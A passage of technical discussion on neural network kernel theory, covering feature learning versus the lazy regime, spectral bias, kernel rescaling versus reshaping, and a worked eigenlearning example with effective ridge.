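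The experiment shows that a large change in the features does not guarantee good predictions, which is a narrower conclusion than the title may suggest. It does not show that the changes are useless, since the same paper contains the staircase results. Shuffled labels are an extreme comparison, and the measures might still rank networks trained on real tasks.

There is also evidence that kernel theory partly describes networks outside the lazy regime. Karkada and colleagues, whose formula predicts kernel eigenvalues from the covariance of the images, found that fully connected networks that learn features also learn Hermite polynomials in the order the formula predicts. This is compatible with the staircase results, because a network can learn simple functions before complicated ones, as the kernel does, and still need far fewer examples than the kernel for the complicated ones. The finding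 supports spectral bias in trained networks, but not the use of κ to calculate how many examples they need.

Helias and colleagues describe two theories of how features change when width and sample size grow together. In one, training multiplies the kernel of the infinitely wide network by a constant. In the other, training changes the kernel's shape to fit the data. Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change k(x) K_n⁻¹ y, so at zero ridge the first kind of change has no effect on the average prediction, and only a change of shape can explain why networks outperform their NTK.

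In the long-tail example, suppose the target lies in one weak mode and training raises that mode's eigenvalue from 0.001 to 1. The mode's learnability rises from 0.009 to 0.90, but the effective ridge only moves from 10.9 to 11.0. The target becomes learnable because its eigenvalue has risen above a threshold that barely changed. The ridge from the remaining weak modes can still make the fit tolerant of noise, but it does not explain the network's advantage over the original kernel.

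Even this description is reliable only if the kernel was learned from other data, as in the pretrained image networks that Wei, Hu and Steinhardt tested. If a network adapts its kernel to the same labels it then fits, the kernel partly reflects the noise in those labels. The eigenlearning equations assume that the noise is independent of the kernel, so they would underestimate the test error.
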